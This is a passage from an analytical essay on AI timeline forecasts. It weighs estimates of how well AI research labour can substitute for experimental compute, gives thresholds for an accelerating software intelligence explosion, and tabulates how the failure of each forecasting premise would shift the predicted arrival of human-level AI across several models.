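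where K is compute for experiments, L is labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, scarce compute puts a ceiling on research however many AI researchers a company runs. The table shows what extra labour achieves when compute stays fixed and γ is 0.5.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
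|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the staff, pay and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Measuring compute in FLOP gives a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment took more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, σ was −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

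The two estimates are near opposite ends of the table, and 27 observations are too few to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts the ratio much higher for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

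A σ near zero is also hard to believe because it would mean that today's companies already employ all the researchers their chips can use. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that extra labour still helps, although the company's compute for experiments presumably grew too.

Some models do not account for shortages of compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which studies when AI can replace researchers' thinking, explicitly leaves them out. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree too widely for theory to settle the matter. The ideal test would give research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, asking managers how much faster they would progress with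 twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to get around σ by asking how much research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, they calculate, the rise must exceed

1 / (return to research × 6.5)

where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. The threshold is then 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which they probably overstated. Even so, that is only 9% per point.

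The result is sensitive to the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. With Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. If half of that progress depended on growing training runs, the threshold would return to about 15%. The problems of scale-dependent algorithms and scarce experiments therefore overlap. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says the link is whether advances found on small models carry over to large ones. If they don't, every promising idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute.

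### Which way each failure moves the date

An error in any of the premises could mean that human-level AI arrives later than the models estimate, and an error in any but the fourth could also mean that it arrives sooner. These errors would affect some models more than others.

| Premise | Later if | Earlier if | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective compute sets capability | Good data runs short | A new method learns from far less | Forecasts from coding uplift | Direct Approach |
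| 2. Algorithms are a fixed multiplier | Training runs stop growing | Larger runs reveal new algorithms | Whitfill and colleagues | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model |
| 3. Current methods are enough | An ingredient is missing | AI finds the ingredient early | Forecasts that reserve probability for failure | Direct Approach, GATE |
| 4. Automation follows | Firms adopt slowly, or AI stays weak at open-ended work | No clear case | Forecasts of an Automated Coder | GATE |
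| 5. Labour and experiments are substitutes | Experiments limit research | AI labour replaces most experiments | Direct Approach, Cotra's anchors | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model |

Forecasts from coding uplift hold up well against doubts about data because they start from what AI already does for programmers. The Direct Approach is more vulnerable because it needs its scaling law to hold over hundreds of trillions of tokens. The forecasts most robust to a missing necessary ingredient are Cotra's, which reserves some probability for compute requirements above all her anchors, and Davidson's, which averages over several kinds of model. GATE is the most vulnerable to the objection that adoption takes time, because its automated tasks raise output immediately.

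Whitfill and colleagues already assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute, so a stall would surprise them least. But the delays they predict are too long if AI labour can replace experiments.

Several of the failures that delay AI would probably happen together. If firms adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less than expected and buy fewer chips. Training runs then stop growing, algorithms that depend on scale yield less, and researchers have less compute for experiments. A simulation that draws these inputs independently would greatly underestimate the probability of such a combination.
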